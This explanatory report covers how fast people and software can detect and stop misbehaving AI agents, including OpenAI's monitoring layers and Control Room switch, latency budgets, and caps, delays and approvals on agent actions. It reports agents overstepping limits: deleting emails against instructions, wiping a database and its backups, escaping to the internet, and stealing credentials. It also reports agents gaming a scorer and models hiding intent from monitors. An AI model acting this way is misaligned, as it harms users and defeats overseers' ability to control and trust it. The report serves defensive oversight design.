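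This evidence is fairly good for the agents that the investigators studied, but it doesn't cover the earlier training runs or the attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The defenders lost two and a half days, just as they would have if an intruder had chosen the weekend on purpose, although such an intruder might have used the time to do more harm.

### Two fast deletions

The agents at Hugging Face apparently avoided destroying anything. Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, the agent set the command to be simulated rather than carried out. Agents doing ordinary work have been less careful.

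In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to wait for approval before acting. It started deleting emails without waiting. Yue noticed and messaged it from a phone to stop, but it kept going until Yue ran to the computer hosting it and stopped it there.

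Yue was watching, understood the problem and decided at once, so the first four stages of oversight latency took very little time. The delay came because Yue had no working stop switch within reach. An instruction to stop is only another message to the agent, which may not act on it.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The company that hosted the data later recovered it, but Crane could not have counted on that.

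Nine seconds is about three times as long as drivers in simulators need to take back control. But someone supervising a coding agent would have to read the command, understand what it would delete and find a way to cancel it. Crane also said that the agent deleted everything with a single command, so stopping it partway may not have saved any of the data. A better stop switch could have helped Yue, but PocketOS needed a safeguard that acted before the command ran.

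## Can automatic monitors and stop switches make up for slow people?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI rebuilt its system for supervising its own agents. Software now does most of the watching and can do some of the stopping. OpenAI has described the system in enough detail to show which stages of oversight latency it shortens.

### Two half-hour limits

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. The detectors pass possible problems to AI investigators, which need more computing power than the detectors do. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

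OpenAI set two 30-minute limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Together, the limits allow up to an hour before that decision, plus the time it takes to halt the agent, though The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* merges them into one.

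Neither limit covers the time before the monitoring system picks anything up, which accounted for most of OpenAI's delay in July.

Responding within an hour is fast enough to prevent some harms but not others. The agents at Hugging Face took about six and a half hours to go from their first command to controlling several clusters, so a team that stopped them an hour after that command would have prevented most of the spread. But they posted their first stolen credentials 26 minutes after obtaining them, when a team working to these limits might not yet have received an alert.

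The second limit also changes what happens when staff are unsure, because under OpenAI's rule they need a reason to let the agent continue rather than a reason to stop it. At Knight Capital, people kept looking for the fault while the losses grew, partly because nobody had told them when to disconnect the system. OpenAI's rule does not help when staff are confident but wrong. If the responders on 27 June took the agents' network scanning for part of the test, they could have dismissed the alert well within half an hour while still following the rule.

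### A fifth more computing

Before the break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The August rules cover all testing and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, they cover every use that involves tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output, though the amount varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

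OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Each layer sends only the cases that look suspicious to the next, which costs much less than having the most capable investigator read everything.

Filtering in layers also protects people's attention, but it can filter out real problems. Suppose each of the four layers passes on 5% of the harmless cases it receives and 95% of the harmful ones. Only about six in a million harmless cases would reach a person, but only 81% of harmful cases would, because a case that one layer drops never reaches the next. The 5% and 95% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the layers make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, fewer harmful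 cases are filtered out and more false alarms get through.

### How Control Room stops a job

In November OpenAI described a stop switch for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks research jobs that use a model, including training, testing and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

OpenAI's Control Room stops an agent by cutting off the model output it needs to choose its next action. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

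The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so the software doesn't have to make a fresh check each time. So a job can keep running briefly on an old answer. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate, but 35 seconds is short compared with the time people need. At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, all the agents together would have taken about two more actions in that time.

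Control Room is a better stop switch than the messages Summer Yue sent to OpenClaw, because it cuts off the model's output and the agent doesn't have to read or obey anything. However, a program the agent has already started on another machine could keep running, and any data already sent can't be taken back.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns. Citigroup's order check did the opposite in 2022, when it lost its price data and let the order through. But failing closed means that a fault in one central service can stop a lot of legitimate research. 凤凰网 reports that this arrangement covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models and that the company is extending it to other research.

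The central record of jobs may be as valuable as the switch's 35-second speed, because people can't stop a job if they don't know it is running. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version of the model family involved.

### The agent that got online in September

A faster stop switch can save hours, as an incident on 20 September 2026 shows. Stan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in a closed training environment at OpenAI managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

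Detection and acknowledgement took about 15 minutes, and decision and halt took the remaining 147 or so. How much Control Room would have helped depends on how long staff took to decide, which Stan's times don't separate from the halt. The table gives four possibilities, all with the same 12 minutes before the alert.

| Case | From alert to decision | From decision to halt | Total from the first question |
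|---|---|---|---|
| What happened on 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | About 162 minutes |
| Control Room, and the monitor orders the stop itself | None | 35 seconds | About 13 minutes |
| Control Room, and staff decide as soon as they acknowledge | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| Control Room, and staff use the full half hour | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 43 minutes |
| Control Room, and staff take two and a half hours to decide | 150 minutes | 35 seconds | About 163 minutes |

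Control Room would have removed about 90% of the delay if staff decided quickly and then struggled to stop the run, but none of it if they spent the time deciding. In every case the agent would still have had the first 12 minutes, which is as long as the agent in the 2 a.m. example needed to copy every customer record.

The 30-minute rule was about a month old by then. If the alert had the highest priority, which seems likely for an agent that had reached the internet, the team should have paused the run about 42 minutes after the first question unless they had ruled out a real problem. The run continued for another two hours. A deadline like this works better if software enforces it, for example by pausing the job if nobody clears the alert within half an hour.

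OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved. The pause affected far more work than the run in which the incident happened.

Some American politicians want to make stop switches mandatory. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, while one by Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the switch to the companies. Under the first bill, the notification and decision stages would take longer because an official in Washington would have to hear about the problem and be persuaded to act. That bill is therefore better suited to dangers that last for days than to an agent that is copying files.

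Two days before the September incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state officials to work toward a stop switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Regular checks might have caught the fault at OpenAI before anyone needed the switch.

Experts also doubt that one switch can reach every copy of a model. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run in data centres around the world, built to have no single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. Control Room avoids part of this problem because it covers only OpenAI's own research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own way to take a model offline.

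### Should software act without asking?

Several security leaders argued at the RSAC conference in March 2026 that people are too slow to approve each step of a defence. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who called for "AI fighting AI" and said breakout times had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds.

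DeSousa's figure matches the fastest case in CrowdStrike's data, not the typical one, and Google Cloud sells automated security. But even the average intruder moves faster than a typical investigation. The argument also doesn't depend on AI, since Hutchins points out that in 2003 computer worms were already spreading faster than people could respond.

Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, gave a different reason, saying that companies already put the least trust in controls that depend on human behaviour and that checking an agent's actions one after another is dull. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which supports her point.

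PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, described a narrower policy, under which the company removes people from the response only when it is certain that a pattern of activity is harmful. Any detector can be wrong, but the policy separates two kinds of alert. Software can immediately stop activity that has no innocent explanation, but a person has to investigate activity that might have one. For example, if an agent copies customer records at night, it could be theft or a scheduled backup.

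In the 2 a.m. example, the alert came three minutes into the copying, so an automatic switch that stopped it 35 seconds after the alert would have protected about 70% of the records. But if the monitor couldn't tell the copying from the nightly backup, the switch would also have interrupted the backup every night.

Smith and Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud want people to supervise the whole process instead of approving individual actions. At PayPal, for instance, a group of simple agents carries out test attacks and reports to a coordinating agent, while a person follows the work from a console. The person has much less to do, but this brings back Mackworth's problem of someone watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong. This kind of supervision works best if software handles the urgent stops and the person has time to notice slower problems.

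### When a safeguard halts good work

An automatic stop that is only occasionally wrong can still make long jobs impractical. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in an early test. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would average two false alarms and have only about a 13% chance of finishing without one. This is tolerable if a false alarm blocks one action and the agent continues with the rest, but not if it ends the job.

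A pause that the user can undo disrupts work less than a shutdown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on long tasks, whose failures during limited internal use had not appeared in earlier tests. OpenAI suspended access and then added a monitor that checks the whole session, not just single actions, for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

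When a pause can be undone like this, the monitor can act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken pause wastes only a few minutes. But each pause gives the user another request to answer, which adds to approval fatigue. Pausing an agent halfway through a database change or a set of linked payments can also do damage.

Automatic systems can also spread a mistake before anyone notices it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers around the world and left many unable to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the update didn't repair them, and technicians had to fix many one at a time, so the disruption to airlines, hospitals and banks lasted far longer than 78 minutes.

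The update was meant to help the software recognise new kinds of attack, so CrowdStrike had a reason to send it quickly. An automated check before release did not catch the error. Afterwards the company said it would release such updates in stages. If it had first sent this one to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Customers in later stages wait longer for protection against a new attack, a delay that may not be justified while the attack is spreading but is justified most of the time.

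OpenAI had a smaller accident of this kind on 11 December 2024, when it installed a new service to monitor its own computers. The service had passed a trial the day before. According to besthub.dev's timeline, the installation began at 2:51 p.m., an alert fired at 3:13, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. Yet the installation continued until 3:20. The first group of servers recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

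Detection and diagnosis were excellent compared with other incidents in this field, but full recovery took another four hours and 22 minutes. The monitoring service had overloaded the control system that engineers needed to remove it, and OpenAI's planned remedies included an emergency way into that system. A stop switch is unreliable if it depends on the system that is failing. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. That design addresses this weakness, but only a real failure or a realistic drill would show whether it works.

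### What monitors miss

A fast stop switch helps only if something triggers it. Hugging Face's AI-assisted triage detected the intrusion in July but rated it too low to wake anyone. OpenAI's monitoring at the time didn't cover every job that used tools. The new rules close much of that gap in coverage, but a monitor can still misclassify what an agent is doing.

Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. A monitor that reads this reasoning can raise an alert before the agent carries out a harmful plan, which few other methods can do. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. The Next Web also quotes earlier OpenAI research, which found that the technique doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent".

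A company also can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work as well on the next, because new models can go wrong in new ways. OpenAI's model for long tasks, for example, failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

An automatic check can also change the behaviour it measures. In July, for example, some agents altered their records to fool a scorer. If developers reward a model for passing the monitor, training may favour agents that merely look harmless. OpenAI says one aim of its monitoring work is to avoid this incentive.

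OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams look for weaknesses. Tests on recorded incidents show whether the monitors would catch a repeat, but not how often they miss something new. Audits are better for that because the auditors also look at work that raised no alert. But audits are slow, so they improve the response to future incidents more than to the current one.

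OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with the agents they watch. This could keep detection fast as agents speed up. But the monitor could also share the agent's blind spots, which speed would not fix, especially if both come from the same family of models.

### Keeping the agent away from the harm

A safeguard that makes an action impossible works however fast the attacker is. For example, an agent that can't reach the backups can't delete them, no matter how much time it has. In Schwartau's rule, the protection time for that harm becomes so long that detection and reaction time hardly matter.

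OpenAI made several changes of this kind after July. It now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It separated risky jobs from the internet and arranged its networks so that a single failure should not let an agent out. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. These last two changes match what went wrong, because the agents used a shared service, the software store, as a message board and later used stolen credentials to get further into Hugging Face.

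By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Isolation and automatic stopping work well together because isolation makes alerts easy to interpret. On an ordinary office network, an agent that contacts an outside server may be doing its job. In an environment with no internet access, any outside contact means something has gone wrong, so software can stop the job without waiting for a diagnosis. This is close to the certainty Khalfan requires, and to the position of the crane driver, who is always right to stop.

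Isolation also fails, as OpenAI found in July and again in September, when agents reached the internet from environments meant to prevent it. A company that trusts its barriers completely has no reason to practise stopping an agent that gets past them, and may discover only during an incident that its stop switch doesn't work.

Prevention also takes time. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and in August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the stricter environments. A training run can do without the internet, but an agent that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its owner can't remove the risk by disconnecting it. The owner can still deny it access to the payroll, the backups and the records of customers who haven't written in, and use the monitors and the stop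 switch for the access that remains.

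## How is a time budget for oversight worked out?

Whether monitors and a stop switch are fast enough depends on how quickly the agent can do harm with the access it still has. A latency budget is the longest oversight latency that a deployment can tolerate, divided among the stages of the response.

### Where the term comes from

The term comes from real-time computing and network engineering. A computer that controls a machine has to respond before a deadline, so engineers limit the time for the whole path from sensor to motor and give each step a share. *End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related measure, maximum reaction time, which is the longest a chain of tasks can take to respond to an event.

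*Why Latency Budgets Fail in Industrial Control Systems*, by the engineering company Promwad, warns against starting a time budget with whatever is easiest to measure. In its example, a controller was fast enough on average, but nobody had set an upper limit for the whole loop. That limit should be based on how much delay the plant can tolerate. Similarly, a time budget for overseeing an AI agent should start with how soon the agent could cause harm and work back to how quickly staff must respond.

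The closest match in human oversight is in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research. The report proposes that AI companies disclose their "time-to-review-and-patch", which adds up the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. The report sets no maximum for this total, so it is a measurement rather than a budget. OpenAI's two half-hour limits are maximums, but they don't cover detection.

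No AI standard seems to define a time budget for human oversight. Under ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), control should ideally pass to a person within "reasonable time". Its follow-up, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was a draft in November 2025, and a European draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems. But according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or what happens if it comes too late.

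Factories and refineries have used more precise terms for years. The alarm timeline in IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) includes an "allowable response time" and a "consequence threshold".

### Adding up the stages

If a harm has a clear point of no return, people can prevent it only if

detection + notification + acknowledgement + decision + halt < time to the point of no return

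Both sides of the inequality count from the start of the harmful action. For gradual harms such as data theft, a rough estimate is more useful:

expected harm ≈ rate of harm × oversight latency

In an invented example, an agent that can read 20 customer records a second starts reading records it has no reason to see, and the company counts each one as harm. The monitor takes a minute to detect this. The on-call engineer acknowledges the alert within three minutes of the monitor sending it, then takes ten minutes to decide what to do. The halt takes 35 seconds, as with OpenAI's Control Room. At night the engineer takes 45 minutes to acknowledge the alert, and the other stages take the same time.

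| Stage | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Notification and acknowledgement | 180 seconds | 2,700 seconds |
| Decision | 600 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Total | 875 seconds | 3,395 seconds |
| Records read | 17,500 | 67,900 |

The budget shows where an improvement would help most. During the day, an instant stop switch would save 700 records, while halving the decision time would save 6,000. At night, the company would gain far more by having someone awake.

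The estimate is too high if the agent runs out of records first. With 14,400 customers on file, the agent would finish in 720 seconds, so a halt after 875 seconds would be too late to protect any of them.

Suppose the company can tolerate losing 500 records. At full speed the agent reads that many in 25 seconds, less than half the time the monitor needs to notice, so faster staff can't solve the problem. To keep the loss to 500, the company has to limit the agent to about 34 records a minute during the day (500 ÷ 875 seconds) and just under nine a minute at night.

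*The Law of Stop* argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. In the example, this would remove the time for acknowledgement and decision, reducing the total to 95 seconds and the loss to 1,900 records, which is still almost four times the tolerable amount.

The calculation also assumes that slowing the agent doesn't delay detection, which may be wrong. Suppose the monitor raises its alert once the agent has read 1,200 records. That takes a minute at full speed but about 35 minutes at 34 records a minute, so the total loss would be about 1,660 records instead of 500. To keep the loss to 500, the company would also have to lower the alert threshold to about 34 records, which would probably cause more false alarms.

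### How workload lengthens the decision

Ten minutes for a decision may be realistic when the reviewer has little else to do. The simplest formula for the effect of workload comes from a model called the M/M/1 queue:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests one reviewer can handle in an hour, λ is the number that arrive in an hour, and W is the average time in hours from a request's arrival until the reviewer clears it.

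The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that one reviewer handles the requests in order, without breaks or fatigue. The formula gives a long-run average, which may not hold during a short burst of requests.

The table shows the results for a reviewer who can handle 30 requests an hour.

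| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear a request | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The review takes two minutes on average, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Going from 27 requests an hour to 29 adds about 7% to the work but triples the total time. Keeping the average at ten minutes requires leaving the reviewer idle for 12 minutes in every hour, though a manager may be tempted to fill that time with more work.

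Above 30 requests an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 36 an hour, an eight-hour shift ends with about 48 unanswered requests, more than an hour and a half of work for the next reviewer.

If the ten-minute decision in the invented example is this queue's average at 24 requests an hour, five more requests an hour would raise the average decision time to an hour and the daytime loss to 77,500 records. That is more than the loss on the night when the engineer was asleep but the queue was short.

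The number of requests also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system handled 75 tasks an hour and had its own reviewer, the first would send 29.4 requests an hour and the second 22.2. By the formula, a request from the first system would take 100 minutes on average, and one from the second just under eight.

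Incidents can also produce a surge of alerts. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that causes 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, roughly the number Anthropic has reported. At that rate, clearing them would take 100 weeks. That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because 50 is what staff review in normal times, not the most they could review. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

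A real team would also review the most serious of the 5,000 flags first, instead of taking them in order of arrival. That shortens the wait for serious flags, but only if the software ranks them correctly, which it didn't at Hugging Face.

### Planning for slow responses

If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the average latency is enough to estimate the total loss over many incidents. But whether each incident stays under a limit, such as 500 records, depends on the slow responses, which an average can hide.

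Engineers can often calculate the longest a machine will take to respond, but they can't do this for a person, who may not answer at all if their phone battery has died. The company therefore has to choose how often it will accept a late response, perhaps once in a hundred alerts, and decide what happens when a response is late. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a defined time window for reviews and a way to reach someone else when the usual reviewer is unavailable. If nobody answers within the window, software can pause the agent.

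Automatic stages have slow cases too. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed language models that direct a robot. One took 4.4 seconds to handle a typical command, but more than 13 seconds for the slowest 5%. In a run with another model that didn't reuse earlier computation, the typical delay rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds late in it. These models weren't monitoring an agent, but a monitor built on a language model could slow down in the same way. A detection time measured at the start of a job may then underestimate the delay near the end.

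Slow stages also tend to occur together. Suppose acknowledgement and the decision are each slow in one case out of ten. If the two were unrelated, both would be slow in only one case out of 100. But an engineer who has just woken up probably decides more slowly as well, and a flood of alerts delays both stages. In the worst case, the two are always slow together, in one case out of ten. To find out how often this happens, the company has to record the whole time from alert to halt for each incident, because separate averages for each stage won't show it.

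### Measuring the times in drills

Nuclear regulators have detailed advice on testing whether people can act in time. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide for staff who judge whether a plant can rely on workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire, for example by closing a valve.

The guide compares the time available with the time needed. The time available runs from the cue (the signal to act) until the harm occurs. The time needed includes the time to diagnose the problem, fetch equipment, walk to the right place, do the job and check that it worked.

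The NRC's method counts time from the cue, so a company that uses it for an agent first has to subtract detection time from the time available. Suppose the harm in the daytime example becomes irreversible after 1,000 seconds. Detection takes 60 seconds, so the staff have 940 left and need 815.

By the NRC's definitions, that makes the response feasible but not necessarily reliable. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. If a crew succeeds in only one of three attempts, the action is feasible but not reliable.

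To allow for delays that a drill can't reproduce, the NRC convened a panel of six experts. They considered a task that took 24 minutes in a hypothetical drill and estimated it would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. After working through several such cases and allowing some time to correct mistakes, they agreed that the available time should be at least twice the drill time. By that standard, the staff in the example would need 1,630 seconds but have only 940.

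The factor of two is a sensible starting point for AI agents, but it comes from a small panel's judgement about fires in nuclear plants. The panel chose it for a planned rule that the NRC later abandoned.

The factor also assumes a realistic drill. The panel warned against picking the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare. Workers should start as far away as they reasonably might be, and wear breathing apparatus if they would need it in a fire. For an agent, a comparable drill would begin without warning on a Sunday night, with the usual engineer at home, and end only when a test agent had stopped. Doubling the three-minute daytime figure would allow only six minutes, but the engineer needs 45 at night.

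The NRC doesn't let plants count fire brigade members among the people available to operate equipment, because they may be busy fighting the fire. Similarly, a company shouldn't count on the same engineer to both stop the agent and restore the customer service it has broken.

It takes a great many drills to reveal very rare failures. If a team passes 20 drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need about 300 passes in a row to bring that figure down to 1%. Few companies could run that many drills, but a company can also use the acknowledgement times of ordinary alerts, which its systems probably record already.

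An ordinary drill starts with an alert, so it doesn't measure detection. Planted flaws, like those used to test reviewers' attention, can measure it, and Pistillo and colleagues propose counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If a company records when it plants each flaw, it can also measure detection time. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

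If staff fail a drill, the NRC's guide suggests changing the procedure, for instance by adding people or keeping equipment where they will need it. If that doesn't help, the plant has to rely on other protection, such as fire barriers or automatic sprinklers.

### Where the method fails

The budget is least reliable when nobody knows how long detection takes. Planted flaws can be used to measure detection time only for the kinds of trouble somebody thought to plant. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for eleven and a half days before the next alert, more than a thousand times the entire daytime budget in the example. A company can at least calculate the loss for several detection times instead of relying on one. Even at 34 records a minute, an agent that goes unnoticed for a day reads about 49,000 records.

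A time budget is also useless against harm done in a single step. For military agents, *The Controllability Trap* proposes a budget measured in consequences instead of time.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) describes a scheme in which each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop and ask for permission when its running total reaches a limit. This can interrupt a series of damaging actions, but it prevents a single irreversible one only if the software checks the score before the action runs.

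The budget also assumes that people decide correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. If a reviewer wrongly clears an alert in two minutes, the timing records show a fast response even though the harm continues.

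Finally, an adversary can choose to attack during the hours when engineers respond most slowly. Against a deliberate attacker, the company in the example should therefore plan for a loss of 67,900 records, even if its engineers usually answer within three minutes.

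## How should the time budget limit what an agent may do?

If a company can't get its engineers to respond faster at three in the morning, it can still reduce the harm an agent could do before they respond. It can cap the agent's speed, delay its riskier actions or require approval for them. These measures all take time or money, so the company should use them only for the actions that need them.

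### Sorting actions

The right control depends mostly on whether people can undo the action and how quickly the harm grows if they don't.

An agent can take an action straight away if someone will review it while it can still be undone. For example, a weekly review of deleted files is enough if the company keeps them for 30 days, but not if it keeps them for only three.

Some harms grow with every action, as when an agent reads customer records or spends money. For these harms, the company can cap the rate of actions, the spending or the volume of data so that the loss stays tolerable until someone steps in.

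A cap doesn't help if a single action does serious harm that nobody can reverse. Either a person has to approve that action, or the system has to delay it long enough for someone to cancel it. If nobody responds, an action that needs approval never happens, but a delayed action goes ahead. A delay therefore protects the company only if something prompts a person to look, such as an alert or a message to the customer.

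The delay also has to be longer than a slow response takes. In the invented customer-records example, the night-time response took about 57 minutes, so a one-hour delay would leave about three minutes to spare. Doubling the response time, as the NRC's expert panel did for nuclear plants, gives a delay of just under two hours. If nobody is on call at weekends, the delay would have to exceed 64 hours, so requiring approval would be simpler.

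| Action | Control | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| People can undo it until after the review | Run now, review later | The action stands |
| Harm builds up over many actions | Cap on rate, spending or data | The loss grows no faster than the cap allows |
| Irreversible, but someone will probably notice a mistake in time | Delay with a chance to cancel | The action goes ahead |
| Irreversible, and serious or hard to notice | Approval beforehand | The action doesn't happen |

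Some actions are hard to classify. A company can count on restoring a deleted database only if the agent can't reach the backups, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too. Reading a medical record changes nothing in the database, but the agent might send the contents to a stranger next. The company has to consider what an action makes possible as well as what it does.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This matters most when someone has hijacked the agent, because its judgement of the risk is then unreliable.

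### How banks delay payments

Banks already use deliberate delays. British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have been able to take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

Singapore's banks have used a different kind of delay since 2022. When a customer sets up a new phone with the digital token that approves transactions, the token doesn't work for at least 12 hours. Someone who has stolen the customer's login details has to wait, which gives the customer time to see the bank's notification and object.

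The British delay affects few honest customers, but it works only if the bank suspects fraud. Singapore's 12-hour delay applies to everyone, so it doesn't depend on detecting fraud. It is tolerable because people rarely change phones, but it would be impractical for every card payment.

A company could use both methods with an AI agent. It could delay every rare but risky change, such as adding a new supplier's bank account, and delay routine payments only when a monitor finds something odd.

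### An agent that edits code

A coding agent can work freely on a separate copy of the code. Programmers can discard its edits, so nobody needs to approve them one by one, and a review the next day is soon enough. This holds only if the agent's test environment has no passwords for live systems, because a faulty program could use them to do damage.

The company needs stricter limits once the code reaches customers. It can release a new version to a small share of them, then wait at least as long as staff need to notice a fault and withdraw the release. Deleting live data or changing who has access to a system should need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate lists resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records among the actions that need a human checkpoint.

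### An agent that makes payments

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices, nobody can reverse a payment, and the company can tolerate losing £2,000. If the agent can spend at most £2,000 in any 60 minutes, a response within 57 minutes keeps the loss to £2,000 or less.

If no alert sounds and the accounts team discovers the problem 24 hours later, the loss could reach £48,000. A second cap could limit the loss to £5,000 in any 24 hours, but the agent would probably hit that cap at the end of the month, when many invoices fall due, and someone would then have to approve the remaining payments. A limit on each payment can't replace these caps, because many small payments can add up to a large loss.

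Ordinary software can check that an invoice matches an order and that the bank account is the one on file. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. They also suggest that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it. A manager waiting for a delivery is therefore a poor choice to approve the supplier's payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because the agent has permission to do all of this. A spending cap would still limit the loss, even if nobody recognised the attack.

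### An agent that handles customer records

The caps in the invented example, about 34 records a minute by day and just under nine at night, limit the loss to 500 records only if the monitor detects a problem within a minute. If the monitor missed the problem and nobody checked on the agent over a 64-hour weekend, the agent could still read about 34,000 records under the night-time cap.

The time budget gives the highest cap the company can accept, but the agent's normal workload often justifies a much lower one. If the agent answers 20 customers an hour and needs one record for each, the company can cap it at 20 records an hour without slowing its work. The loss over the same weekend would then be at most 1,280 records.

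The agent can correct an address without approval if the system keeps the old version. It should need approval to send records outside the company or to delete anything permanently.

| Agent | Run now, review later | Cap | Approve or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits code | Changes to a separate copy | Share of customers who receive a new version | Deleting live data, changing access rights |
| Makes payments | Drafting payments and matching invoices | Spending per hour and per day | Large payments, new bank accounts |
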